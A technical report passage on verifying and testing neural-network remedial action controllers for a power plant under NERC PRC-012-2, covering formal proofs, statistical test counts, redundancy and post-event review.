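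An end-to-end test at the plant would open a line and trip a generating unit. NERC accepts that such tests aren't feasible for many schemes, so owners may test in segments. The plant's scheme divides into the circuits that carry breaker positions to the controller, the controller's logic, and the trip circuits to units 1 and 2. Each segment has its own testing deadline, and a correct operation in a real event counts as a test of the segments involved. If line A fails and the scheme correctly trips only unit 1, the owner still has to test the trip circuit to unit 2.

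With the trip circuits disconnected, an engineer can test the logic on all 64 cases by hand. Each of the two lines and four units has two positions, which gives 2⁶ combinations. There would be only twenty cases if the scheme's logic depended on how many units are running, but it also depends on which ones. At five minutes each, testing all 64 takes less than six hours.

### Inputs tested one at a time

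PRC-012-2 requires the owner to test every input and every segment, but not every combination of inputs. NERC also accepts logic far more complex than the plant's, and lists personal computers among the platforms that have worked reliably.

Some schemes already in service are too large to test case by case. At the Jim Bridger plant, the scheme's grid states and contingencies make over 18,000 combinations. Testing each for five minutes would take about nine weeks of continuous work. Engineers can avoid testing them all because the scheme applies the same kind of formula in every state. Once they have checked the formula and the stored coefficients, they can work out how the arming level changes between the cases they tested.

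A network has no such shortcut. An engineer can run it to see what it does in any one state, but correct actions at 600 MW and 620 MW don't show what it would do at 610 MW. Even if each of the 200 measurements were counted only as high or low, there would be roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years.

The learned controller could still pass R8 as NERC wrote it. An engineer could set each input high and then low, which takes 400 tests, and compare the controller's action each time with the expected result. For a frozen network, the expected result would be the output of the approved copy on the same readings. A match would show that the owner had installed the right file and connected the wires correctly, but the approved copy's actions might still be poor ones.

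The written scheme's table gives both the expected result and the right action, so one test checks both the equipment and the decision. For a learned controller, R8 can carry over almost unchanged as a test of equipment, but the evidence about decisions has to come from another source. The reviewer needs that evidence before the controller goes into service.

### California's limits on complexity

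Planners also keep schemes simple for reasons unrelated to testing. California ISO, the state's main grid operator, has advised in its planning guidelines that a scheme should respond to no more than six contingencies and monitor no more than four elements or variables. If such a scheme checked only whether each variable was above or below a set level, it would have at most 6 × 2⁴ = 96 cases, which would take about a day to test.

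California ISO tightened its guidelines because of its electricity market. Millar (2023), in *Decision on ISO Planning Standards*, told the operator's board that complicated schemes could stop the market software from settling on a schedule. The software might schedule a generator at high output, which would create the overload that triggers the scheme, and then lower the generator's schedule to avoid the trigger. The scheme would then no longer apply, so the next round of the calculation would raise the schedule again, and the cycle would repeat.

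The revised guidelines set limits on armed generation by its maximum capacity instead of its output at the time, so that the armed amount doesn't move with the schedule. They also generally call for:

- tripping only generation or load that is at least 10% effective, meaning that a 100 MW cut relieves the overloaded line by at least 10 MW;
- monitoring nothing more than one substation away from where the generation connects;
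- tripping a battery while it charges or while it discharges, but not both.

The board approved the revision by five votes to none, according to California ISO's *Decision on ISO Planning Standards* (2023). California ISO is now reviewing a different limit, on how much generation a scheme may drop. Its *2026 ISO Planning Standards Update* (2026) schedules the board's vote for 28 October 2026.

The learned plant controller would conflict with several of these guidelines. It reads 200 measurements instead of four, some of them from other substations, and what it trips depends on the flows at that moment. The guidelines allow exceptions, but even with an exception and a reviewer's approval, the owner would still have to explain to the market operator how the software should predict the controller's actions.

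### Predictable but too large to list

Logic is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same action. It is enumerable, for practical purposes, if people can list and check every case. The twenty-case table is both, which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

| | People can list every case | Too many cases to list |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs always give the same action | The twenty-case table | A frozen network that takes its highest-scoring action |
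| Action or timing may vary | The table with signals arriving over a busy Ethernet link | A network that chooses at random among likely actions, or keeps learning |

NERC does not require strict determinism even for schemes with written logic. An Ethernet link may deliver one message almost immediately and delay the next, depending on other traffic. In its notes, NERC asks the owner to discuss the performance of such links but does not rule them out. The owner can usually give a longest expected delay, which a reviewer can add to the scheme's operating time.

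Choosing actions at random is harder to defend. It is useful in training, but a reviewer should insist that the network always take its most probable action in service.

A deterministic network is easier to test because an engineer can repeat a failed test and get the same failure, or compare the installed network with the approved copy. The copies could still disagree when two actions have almost equal scores, because two processors may round numbers differently. But determinism gives the reviewer no information about untested states.

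### Proving a property of the network

The plant's safety case requires that the controller trip nothing while both lines are in service and within their ratings. A reviewer can write this as a statement about the network alone. Let X be the set of all readings that fit the description. Of the 256 possible actions, 81 leave every unit connected and 175 trip at least one. If the controller always takes the action with the highest score, the requirement is:

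for every x in X: best no-trip score > best trip score

Formal verification is the attempt to prove such a statement mathematically. The reviewer doesn't have to list the members of X, so it doesn't matter that there are too many to count.

A much smaller network shows how the proof works. Suppose it has one input, the plant's total output s in hundreds of megawatts, and trips a unit whenever its trip score is above zero. It has two inner neurons of a common type, the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

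neuron 1 = max(0, s − 4)

neuron 2 = max(0, s − 6)

trip score = neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 3

With both lines in service, s can be anything from 0 to 8. The reviewer wants to prove that the trip score never rises above zero.

Bound propagation pushes this whole range through the network, one layer at a time. Neuron 1 must lie between 0 and 4, and neuron 2 between 0 and 2. The trip score is therefore at most 4 − 0 − 3 = 1. Because 1 is above zero, this bound doesn't prove the requirement, but it doesn't show a false trip either. The bound combines neuron 1's highest value with neuron 2's lowest, and these cannot occur together because both neurons depend on the same s.

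The usual remedy is to split the range and carry formulas through the network, rather than only the end points. When s is below 6, neuron 2 is zero and neuron 1 is at most 2, so the score is at most −1. When s is 6 or more, both neurons are positive or zero and the score is (s − 4) − (s − 6) − 3 = −1. The small network therefore never trips a unit at any output from 0 to 800 MW while both lines are in service.

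Mixed-integer encoding gets an exact answer by turning each neuron into a yes-or-no choice. If z is the number entering a neuron and h is the number leaving it, and z must lie between a negative number L and a positive number U, the encoding adds a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Uδ, h ≤ z − L(1 − δ)

The four inequalities force h to equal z when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0, so they reproduce the neuron exactly. A standard optimisation program then searches all inputs and switch settings for the highest trip score, which here would be −1. If the highest score were positive, the program would also return the readings that produce it, and the developer could run that case in the simulator.

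The plant's network has 512 inner neurons and so up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, switch settings. The program can discard most of them in large groups, but its running time may still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Bound propagation also helps here, because a neuron needs no switch if bound propagation shows that its input is positive for every member of X.

It is easier to prove that the action stays the same when every reading moves by up to 1% from a recorded state. This protects against small meter errors near tested states but does not cover any other states, so a reviewer should not accept it in place of a proof over the whole of X.

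### Proofs on power-system networks

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied verification to neural networks for test grids with 57 to 793 buses, or nodes. The neural networks take the demand at each point on the grid and predict the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages, line flows and generators within limits. Grid operators normally find these settings with a slow calculation. The researchers describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large neural networks of this kind.

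For each limit, the verifier calculates the largest violation the neural network could cause over the whole range of demands. If that value is zero, the network never breaks the limit. Otherwise, the value is still an upper bound on the violation. Giraud and colleagues report substantially smaller worst-case violations than in ordinary networks, which is a weaker result than no violations.

They achieved this by adding a penalty to the training score for the worst violation that bound propagation cannot rule out. Ordinary training penalises only the violations that occur in the training examples. Earlier methods ran a mixed-integer search at every training step, which was too slow for large grids. The plant's developer could similarly penalise the highest trip score possible while both lines are in service. The reviewer would still have to verify the finished network, because a penalty during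 training doesn't guarantee the result.

What the network predicts affects what anyone can prove about it. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs:

- One predicts generator settings, and a separate program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. That program works by repeated approximation, so bound propagation can't pass through it to the line flows.
- The other predicts the voltage at every bus. The verifier can then calculate the flow on a line from just four of the network's outputs and ignore the others.

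The second design is easier to verify, but its predicted voltages may not match the demand the network started from. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% between total generation and total load. They also report errors at single buses, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. A proof that the predicted line flows are safe doesn't quite establish that the real flows would be safe.

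Verification has also become faster. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) reports a speed-up of more than 100 times over Gurobi 10.0, a leading commercial optimisation program, from using α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, and checking many limits in one run. Extra layers added to the network can find the largest of thousands of possible violations. These layers need only ReLUs, because the larger of two numbers a and b is a + max(0, b − a). The same method would let a verifier compare the plant's 175 trip actions with its 81 no-trip actions in a single run.

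The verification problem also included physical equations, which exclude impossible states from X. With both of the plant's lines in service, for example, line A cannot carry 400 MW while line B carries nothing. Without the equations, the verifier could report a false trip in that state, which would be harmless because those flows cannot occur. But a broken meter on line B could produce those readings, so the reviewer should ask for a second proof that allows any one reading to be wrong.

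The plant's other main requirement, that the flow on the surviving line fall to 500 MW within five seconds, is much harder to prove. The controller makes five decisions in that time, and each changes the readings for the next. The verifier would need five copies of the network, with 2,560 neurons in all, linked by equations for the units and lines. Giraud and colleagues' networks predict a single operating point, so their results don't show that this is feasible. Even a proof would depend on the equations being right.

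### Counting failure-free tests

For requirements that nobody can prove, the reviewer can run a large number of random tests. Suppose the controller mishandles a fraction p of line failures. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer wants a controller this bad to have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

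n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the reviewer needs 2,995 tests. Making p ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the plant has two line failures a year at high output, a scheme that misses one in 1,000 of them will fail to operate about once in 500 years. A few thousand simulated tests can therefore support a reasonable claim about dependability. Security requires far more testing, because showing that false actions occur no more than once in ten years takes the 47 million armed test decisions calculated earlier.

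Formal proof and simulation could divide the work. The requirement not to trip while both lines are healthy suits formal proof because it concerns one decision at a time. That requirement would also need the most tests. Restoring a safe flow after a line failure suits simulation because it takes several decisions and depends on how the plant responds.

The reviewer has to set the number of tests in advance. If the plan allows one failure, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. A reviewer who runs 2,995, sees one failure and overlooks it has much weaker evidence than the table shows for that many tests.

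Repeated submissions cause a similar problem, even with new test cases each time. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submitted 14 versions with that failure rate, it would be slightly more likely than not that at least one passed. The reviewer can correct for this by starting with a 2.5% allowed chance of passing such a controller and halving it at each later attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt would then take about 3,690 tests, and each later attempt about 690 more than the one before.

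### Tests that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the reviewer creates 3,000 tests by simulating 30 storms and failing a line at 100 different moments in each. If the controller always handles either all the failures in a storm or none of them, the reviewer has only 30 independent tests. Passing all 30 rules out only a failure rate above about 9.5%.

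The truth will usually lie between these extremes. With m tests in each storm and a correlation ρ between their results, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is:

effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 makes the 3,000 tests equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which support a failure rate of about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Simulating 3,000 different storms with one line failure in each would avoid this reduction but require more preparation.

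Even independent tests can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Suppose one line failure in 100 happens while another important line is already out. A random batch of 3,000 line failures would contain about 30 such cases. A controller that mishandled one in 20 of them would have about a 21% chance of passing all 30.

The reviewer can test more of the rare cases than chance would provide and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs:

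overall failure rate = 0.99 × ordinary rate + 0.01 × rare-case rate

If the controller passes 2,995 ordinary tests and 299 rare ones, the two bounds are 0.1% and 1%, and the overall bound is about 0.11%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The 299 extra tests are worth running because they also show whether the controller has a particular weakness that an average would hide.

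The weights are estimates. If the second line were out in 5% of cases instead of 1%, the overall bound would rise to about 0.15%. The reviewer also cannot weight a condition that no one has thought of.

### When the simulator is wrong

Every simulated test can also mislead because the simulator differs from the grid. Let p be the controller's failure rate in the simulator, and let ε be the share of line failures in which the simulator shows a pass but the real plant would fail. Then:

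real failure rate ≤ p + ε

More tests reduce the uncertainty about p but do not reduce ε. If the simulator is wrong in this way once in 200 cases, then 29,956 tests without a failure support a real failure rate of about one in 200, not one in 10,000.

The direct way to measure ε is to compare the simulator with real line failures. To show that ε is below 1%, the reviewer would need 299 failures that the simulator predicted correctly. The plant has two failures a year, so collecting that many would take about 150 years.

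The reviewer has to rely on indirect checks. Engineers can measure how fast each unit ramps and how late each reading arrives, and compare these figures with the simulator's. If they can't measure a figure precisely, they can vary it between tests. For example, if the line B reading might be delayed by up to three seconds, the batch should cover delays from zero to three seconds, with extra tests at three.

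Errors in grid models are a real risk, and at Jim Bridger they helped stop most of the PNNL team's simulation sequences from running. A model that runs smoothly with the wrong generator settings is more dangerous to a reviewer than one that crashes, because nothing in the test results would reveal the error.

### Trained agents after an unexpected outage

Trained agents that do well in ordinary conditions can do badly as soon as something breaks. In Malik's 2026 experiment, the agent without a shield survived less than a third as long, on average, when Malik forced a line out of service. A remedial action scheme exists to deal with line outages, so a reviewer should judge an agent by the runs with forced outages, not the undisturbed ones.

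This pattern is unsurprising because training maximises an average, so a mistake in a rare state barely lowers the agent's score. With the plant's reward, leaving line B overloaded scores 160 points less than tripping two units. If the overload arises in one training run out of 10,000, the mistake lowers the average by only 0.016 points, which a tiny improvement in everyday operation would outweigh. Developers can make outages more common in training than in real operation, but the agent may still respond poorly to the kinds they leave out.

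Malik's shielded two-level agent survived the forced outages, which is encouraging. But even 20 independent runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and a grid owner would want that limit to be hundreds of times lower.

RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network contests have also tested agents under attack. One track in 2020 included a simulated opponent that disconnected lines at times the agent could not predict. Van der Sar and colleagues list the 2021 theme as "run a power network with trust". Contests like these are a good way to compare how well training methods cope with surprises, but a contest score ranks agents against one another on a fixed set of scenarios. It doesn't give a reviewer the failure rate of a particular controller at a particular plant.

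A reviewer can borrow the idea of an opponent, a program that searches for the line outages and meter errors that do the most harm. This search often finds a failure in far fewer runs than random testing. Each failure gives the developer something to fix, but the reviewer can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because the program chose them for being harmful.

### Testing the real equipment

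In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the actual controller to a real-time simulator. The simulator sends the controller electrical signals like those from the plant's meters and breakers. When the controller sends back trip signals, the simulator disconnects simulated units.

These tests can find faults that testing the software alone would miss. Someone may have swapped the readings for lines A and B, or supplied megawatts to an input scaled in hundreds of megawatts. The processor may take more than a second to produce a decision when it is busy recording data. The trip wires for units 1 and 2 may be crossed. R8 already calls for a timing check with the settings in service, so a hardware test would fit easily into the owner's test procedure.

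Hardware tests are slow. If each test takes a minute, including the reset, 2,995 tests take about 50 hours and 29,956 take three weeks. The 47 million armed decisions needed for the security claim would take a year and a half. The reviewer can run the large batches in software and repeat a few hundred of the same cases on the hardware. If the actions and their timing match, the software results probably apply to the installed controller. A hardware test still uses a simulated grid, so it does not reduce the errors in the grid model.

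### Running in shadow

In shadow operation, the network receives live readings from the plant and records the actions it would take, but has no connection to the breakers, which the written scheme still controls. Because the network takes no corrective action, it appears to fall outside the definition of a remedial action scheme, and the owner could probably start shadow operation before submitting anything under R1.

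Shadow operation exposes the network to real noise, real delays and combinations of flows that nobody thought to simulate. Engineers can examine every false trip it proposes, at no risk to the grid. They can also check the simulator continuously by comparing its prediction for each second with the actual readings. Nearly all of these comparisons will come from ordinary conditions, where the simulator is most likely to be right.

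Evidence about false trips accumulates slowly. If the network proposes none in a year, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below three a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten years would take 30 years without a false trip. Thirty plants running the same network could collect 30 years of operating data in one year, but the data would cover only one summer and one winter, and plants in the same region would share many of the same disturbances.

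Shadow operation is an even weaker test of what the controller does after a line failure. The plant can expect about two useful events a year, and only the network's first decision in each is a fair test. Suppose line A fails at 600 MW and the network proposes to ramp the units down. The written scheme trips unit 1 a fifth of a second later, and the next readings show 400 MW on line B and no overload, so the engineers never find out whether the ramp would have worked.

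## What counts as a component failure when the decision comes from a trained network?

Random tests, proofs and shadow operation all check for bad decisions by the network. PRC-012-2 has two tests for broken parts, and every scheme must pass both unless it has the limited impact designation. These tests work well for a learned controller's hardware, but neither covers a bad decision that the network makes while every part is working.

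### Two tests for one faulty part

Part 4.1.4 of the standard deals with false actions. If one part malfunctions and causes an inadvertent operation, the result has to satisfy five conditions:

- the BES remains stable;
- no cascading occurs;
- no line or other equipment exceeds its rating;
- voltages, and the changes in them, stay within the limits that planners set for the period after a contingency;
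- the brief voltage swings during the event stay within acceptable limits.

Part 4.1.5 covers missed actions. If a single component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standard, TPL-001-4, requires for that event. In NERC's example, a short circuit makes a power plant unstable unless a scheme trips one of its units. If a single relay fails and prevents the trip, the plant becomes unstable and the scheme fails the test. A scheme built for an extreme event needs no redundancy to pass, because the planning standard sets no performance requirements for such events.

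The plant's learned controller is wired to trip all four units. Its worst false trip is too large for the limited impact designation, so it has to pass both tests. It currently fails Part 4.1.4 because a fault in its processor could trip all four units, and the surrounding grid cannot withstand the loss of 800 MW.

### Accepted remedies

Henneberg and Erwin suggest the phrase "immunity to single component failure" instead of "redundancy", because duplicating parts is only one way to achieve that immunity. With duplication, the plant could have two controllers, each with its own sensors, communications channel and trip circuits. NERC adds that redundant schemes should draw power from separately protected circuits, so that one blown fuse cannot disable both.

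The owner can also arm more generation than necessary. If line A fails at 600 MW with units 1, 2 and 3 running, the written scheme could trip both units 1 and 2. If one breaker stuck, tripping the other unit would still bring the flow on line B down to 400 MW. NERC accepts over-arming only if tripping the whole armed amount does no other harm to reliability. At 800 MW, the scheme would have to trip three units, or 600 MW, but the surrounding grid can safely lose only 500 MW.

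An automatic backup takes a different action when the first one fails. For example, if the breaker on the low-voltage side of a transformer doesn't open, the scheme can open the one on the high-voltage side. An operator can also provide the backup by hand if the equipment's ratings allow enough time. That would be realistic if line B could carry 800 MW for several minutes, but not if it could do so for only five seconds.

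For false actions, the usual remedy is voting, so that one faulty processor out of three cannot trip anything by itself.

### The learned controller, part by part

| Part | Example of a problem | Do the two tests cover it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The meter on line B sticks at 600 MW | Yes | A second meter, or fixed logic that compares readings |
| Communications | A link fails and 60 readings freeze | Yes | A second link on another route |
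| Processor | A memory error changes one of the weights | Yes | Voting among three processors |
| Trip circuit | The breaker of unit 1 sticks | Yes | A second breaker, or over-arming |
| Trained network | It trips four units while both lines are healthy | No, because no part has failed | Fixed logic outside the network |

Sensor failures count as component failures, but they take much more work to analyse for a trained network than for the written scheme. If one breaker contact gives the wrong position, a reviewer can look up the resulting action in the scheme's table. The network takes 200 readings, and any of them could be wrong by any amount in any state of the grid. Unless the grid can tolerate the controller's worst false action, the owner has to show that no single wrong reading leads to an unacceptable trip. In effect, Part 4.1.4 already requires a formal proof that allows for one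 wrong reading, or the best available substitute.

The reviewer also has to consider readings in groups. If 60 of them come from a distant substation over one link, a single failure can freeze them all. NERC's notes also call for alarms to dispatchers when channel equipment is faulty.

Processor faults are the easiest to catch. Two processors that run the same frozen network on the same readings should almost always agree, so a disagreement usually means that one has a fault. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper on voting between neural networks, describes this arrangement but does not test it, on the expectation that a test would show only random hardware errors, such as a bit of memory flipped by radiation.

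### A wrong decision with nothing broken

Suppose all 200 readings are accurate, the processor calculates correctly and the installed file matches the approved one, but an unusual, harmless pattern of voltages leads the trained network to trip all four units. Engineers looking for a failed part would find none. Part 4.1.4 covers only inadvertent operations caused by a component malfunction, so nobody would have had to study this trip in advance.

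An earlier version of the standard, which never became enforceable, required the grid to meet its performance requirements after a scheme operated inadvertently, without specifying a faulty component as the cause. NERC deliberately narrowed this to single component malfunctions so that owners could use security features such as voting to prevent false operations. The narrower test is reasonable when the main threat is a faulty relay, but it excludes what may be the most likely cause of a false trip by a learned controller, which is a wrong decision by the network when every component is working.

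Another, broader item on the reviewer's checklist requires the reviewer to verify that someone has identified the effects of incorrect operation, whatever its cause, but it doesn't require those effects to be acceptable. If the coordinator learned that a bad decision would cause voltage collapse, it might still have to rely on its general power to raise a reliability issue.

The coordinator might instead classify the trained network as a component. NERC lets the coordinator make the final decision on which parts count as components, and the examples of redundant components include logic devices that make decisions based on inputs. A wrong decision by the network would then be a malfunction, and both tests would apply. But the owner could reply that the network did exactly what its approved weights specify. Under the current wording, the owner probably has the better argument.

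### Design errors in written logic

The two tests can miss an error in written logic in the same way. Suppose an engineer mistakenly enters "trip one" in the table for when line A has failed and four units are running. The scheme would leave 600 MW on a 500 MW line even with every part working, and a duplicate controller with the same table would repeat the mistake.

If a written scheme's table has an error in one of its twenty cells, a reviewer who checks them all will find it. The engineer can then correct that cell and confirm that the other nineteen have not changed. A network's mistake may depend on thousands of weights, and training it to act correctly in one state may change what it does in others. The owner of the written scheme can therefore aim to have no design errors left when it enters service, but the owner of the network has to estimate how often it will make wrong decisions.

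This difference is smaller for written schemes as large as Jim Bridger's, where a few errors could remain too.

### Why a second copy hardly helps

Duplication works because independent failures seldom coincide. Suppose the plant has two controllers, either of which can trip units, and each wrongly does nothing in 1% of line failures. If their errors are independent, both do nothing in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of line failures. If they run the same network on the same readings, they make the same errors, so both do nothing in 1% of line failures.

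Many real pairs fall between these extremes. Let p be the failure rate of each controller and β the share of its failures that have a common cause. Then, approximately:

both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p = 1% and a tenth of the failures are shared, the probability that both controllers fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is 11 times the rate for independent controllers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. Adding a third controller with the same shared failures would lower the probability that all fail only to about 0.10%.

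Voting also fails to block a false trip if three copies of one network make the same error on the same voltages, because all three vote to trip. Over-arming doesn't help with a missed action either, because a network that outputs no action won't trip any extra units.

### Networks trained separately

The owner could train a second network from scratch, using different data and a different design. The available measurements of how well this works come from tasks such as image recognition, so they are only a rough guide to grid control.

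Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of networks to classify small images. They varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60 between their errors. For two controllers with failure rate p and error correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is:

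both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each network fails in 1% of cases (p = 1%) and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.60, both would fail together in 0.60% of cases. The second network would therefore prevent about four in ten of the first network's failures, compared with 99 in 100 if the two failed independently.

Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different sensor data worked better but still didn't match independent systems. At the plant, a second network that used breaker positions and unit outputs would probably add more protection than one that used the same 200 measurements.

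Gottschalk and colleagues also explain that assuming independence is attractive because it greatly reduces the number of tests needed. For a single controller, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests. If two controllers failed independently, each would only have to be better than one in 100. Showing that takes 368 tests for each, or 736 in total, allowing for the need for both results to hold. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.60, two controllers that each fail once in 100 cases fail together about once in 166. The reviewer could avoid assuming independence by testing the pair together, but that would take 29,956 tests again.

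A different type of model may share fewer errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared models trained on the same data. On images, the errors of two image-recognition networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model. The pattern was less clear for house prices, where the errors of two ordinary neural networks also correlated with those of a simple linear formula. Li and colleagues also trained eight models, leaving a different input out of each, and the models' errors still had moderate to strong correlations. Removing a few of the plant's 200 readings from the second network would therefore probably do little to reduce shared errors.

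Human programmers also make shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed together more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Gaps in a shared specification are one cause of such failures, and two networks trained with the same reward and simulator can fail together for a similar reason. The paper also cites later work that found useful gains from multiple versions even without independence, so a second network may still be worth having.

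*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures such gains as "redundancy effectiveness", which is the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. For the plant's pair, it would be 40% at a correlation of 0.60. With a tenth of failures shared, it would be 90%, even though the pair would fail together 11 times as often as independent controllers. A reviewer should therefore ask for the joint failure rate as well.

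### When good proposals disagree

Networks can also choose different but equally acceptable actions. Suppose all four units are producing 150 MW when line A fails. Tripping any one unit would leave a safe 450 MW on line B, but three networks each choose a different unit. A voter that needs two votes for the same unit trips nothing, and line B stays at 600 MW.

If any network can trip units by itself and two networks choose different units, the plant loses 300 MW and drops below its required minimum of 400 MW. It is better for the networks to vote on how much generation to cut and for fixed logic to choose the units.

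### Corrupted readings

A stuck meter counts as a component failure, but a working meter can also cause the network to make a mistake. Suppose in a certain state the network trips a unit when a nearby voltage falls below 95% of normal. The true voltage is 95.3%, and a meter that is accurate to within 1% shows 94.9%. The network wrongly trips the unit, although the meter is within its specification. A similar error might arm the written scheme slightly early, but the scheme still would not act until a line failed.

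Fixed logic can catch many larger errors by comparing readings. With both lines healthy and the plant producing 600 MW, each line carries 300 MW. If the meter on line B sticks at 600 MW, the two line readings add up to 900 MW, which doesn't match the units' output. An attacker could avoid this check by also changing line A's reading to zero, so that the readings match those for a loss of line A. A guard that also required line A's breaker contacts to show an open line would block the trip, unless the attacker had forged that signal too. The two single-part tests don't cover an attack that changes several readings at once.

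Evidence from grid control is only partly reassuring. Hagmar and colleagues' agent coped with measurement errors in most scenarios, but Part 4.1.4 does not allow even one malfunction to have an unacceptable result. The simulated opponent in RTE's contests attacked power lines but did not tamper with measurements.

### The automotive approach

The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and for hazards that arise without one, both published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The older ISO 26262 series covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when the system is free of such faults. One cause it lists is a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and it notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

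ISO calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In one example, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The functional insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

The weakness can also be an insufficiency of specification, as it would be at the plant if the reward penalized overloads too little. A network that misjudges an unusual pattern of voltages has a performance insufficiency, even if its reward is sound.

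Under ISO 21448, the developer looks for possible weaknesses and triggering conditions, and assesses how the system responds to them. If the response is unacceptable, the developer can change the system, restrict its use or have it hand over control. The developer then evaluates the known dangerous scenarios and, separately, the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified.

The developer also sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target, such as an endurance run of a certain length without dangerous behaviour. ISO's examples use letters in place of numbers, so the developer must choose and defend the figures. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would not cover the forged readings.

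### A corresponding test for the grid

For learned controllers, NERC could bring back the broader wording on false actions from its earlier standard. It would then require that, with every component working, no action the controller can take would breach the five conditions in Part 4.1.4. The plant's owner could meet this test by limiting the possible loss to 500 MW or by using the guard that checks breaker contacts. With the guard, a false trip would require both a bad decision and a false contact signal. ISO similarly distinguishes a weakness that leads directly to danger from one that does so only in combination with another.

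To test for missed actions, the owner would have to assume that the network does nothing, or makes matters worse, after a line failure, and the grid would still have to meet the planning requirements. A guard that hands control to the written table could satisfy this test if the table has its own sensors and can always act in time.

An owner who can't meet these tests might propose a maximum rate of wrong decisions instead. If a false trip could collapse the regional grid, a coordinator might reasonably demand no more than one in 1,000 years, and demonstrating that rate would take about 4.7 billion armed test decisions. Errors in the simulator would probably make the result meaningless, so a coordinator should accept a rate only when the grid could survive a wrong decision.

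Written schemes might not need the new test. ISO 21448 is not intended for existing functions, such as airbags, that have well-trusted verification methods. NERC could make a similar exception for any scheme whose logic a reviewer has checked case by case.

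## Can each action of a learned controller be judged right or wrong afterwards?

Besides the tests for broken parts, PRC-012-2 requires the owner to review a scheme's performance each time it operates, or fails to operate when it should. If the four-unit plant's learned controller tripped a unit, the meters would show whether the overload went away. It is harder to tell whether the controller acted for a good reason and as its designer intended, because training produces a network but no written account of correct behaviour.

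### Four questions about every operation

Under R5, the owner has 120 full calendar days, or another period agreed with the Reliability Coordinator, to help answer four questions:

- Did events or conditions on the grid appropriately trigger the scheme?
- Did the scheme respond as designed?
- Was it effective against the problem it was there to solve?
- Did its operation have any unintended or adverse effect on the BES?

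The owner must answer every question. Under NERC's rules, omitting one is a "high" severity violation, and omitting two or more is "severe". The owner sends the analysis to the coordinator only if it finds a deficiency.

Henneberg and Erwin describe two cases that don't count as errors. If one of two redundant schemes fails to act but the other keeps the grid in acceptable condition, there is no incorrect operation. If a scheme fails to arm and nothing happens that would require it to act, there is no failure to operate.

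An engineer can usually tell afterwards whether a written scheme acted correctly. *Introduction to Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) in the West* (Henneberg, Paull and Nuthalapati, 2017) describes an operation of WECC-1, a very large scheme that monitors the lines between California and Oregon. On 14 April 2017, two of the 500 kV lines were out of service for scheduled work when a third tripped. The scheme cut 1,300 MW of generation in the Pacific Northwest to relieve the remaining paths. To judge such an action, an engineer can confirm the outages from breaker records, look up the planned action for that combination of outages, compare the flows before and after, and check for side effects such as a fall in frequency.

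### One line failure at the plant

Suppose the plant's four units are producing 180 MW each, or 720 MW in total, when line A fails. The learned controller immediately trips unit 1, which leaves 540 MW on line B, and lowers unit 2's output by 10 MW a second. After four seconds, line B carries 500 MW.

The records show that this was effective, because the flow on line B reached 500 MW within the required five seconds and the plant kept more than the required 400 MW. Engineers can look for adverse effects in the recorded voltages, frequency and actions of nearby schemes, as they would for a written scheme.

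The failure of line A does not settle the triggering question. Suppose a nearby voltage dipped in the same second, and the network would have tripped unit 1 in response to the dip alone. The action was then right only by luck, and the next harmless dip would cause an inadvertent operation. A voltage dip could not trigger the written scheme, because its table does not include voltage.

It is harder still to judge whether the controller acted as designed. A scheme following the written table would have tripped two units, but the learned controller tripped one and ramped another. Nobody had specified that response in advance, so an engineer has no entry to compare it with.

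### What could "as designed" mean?

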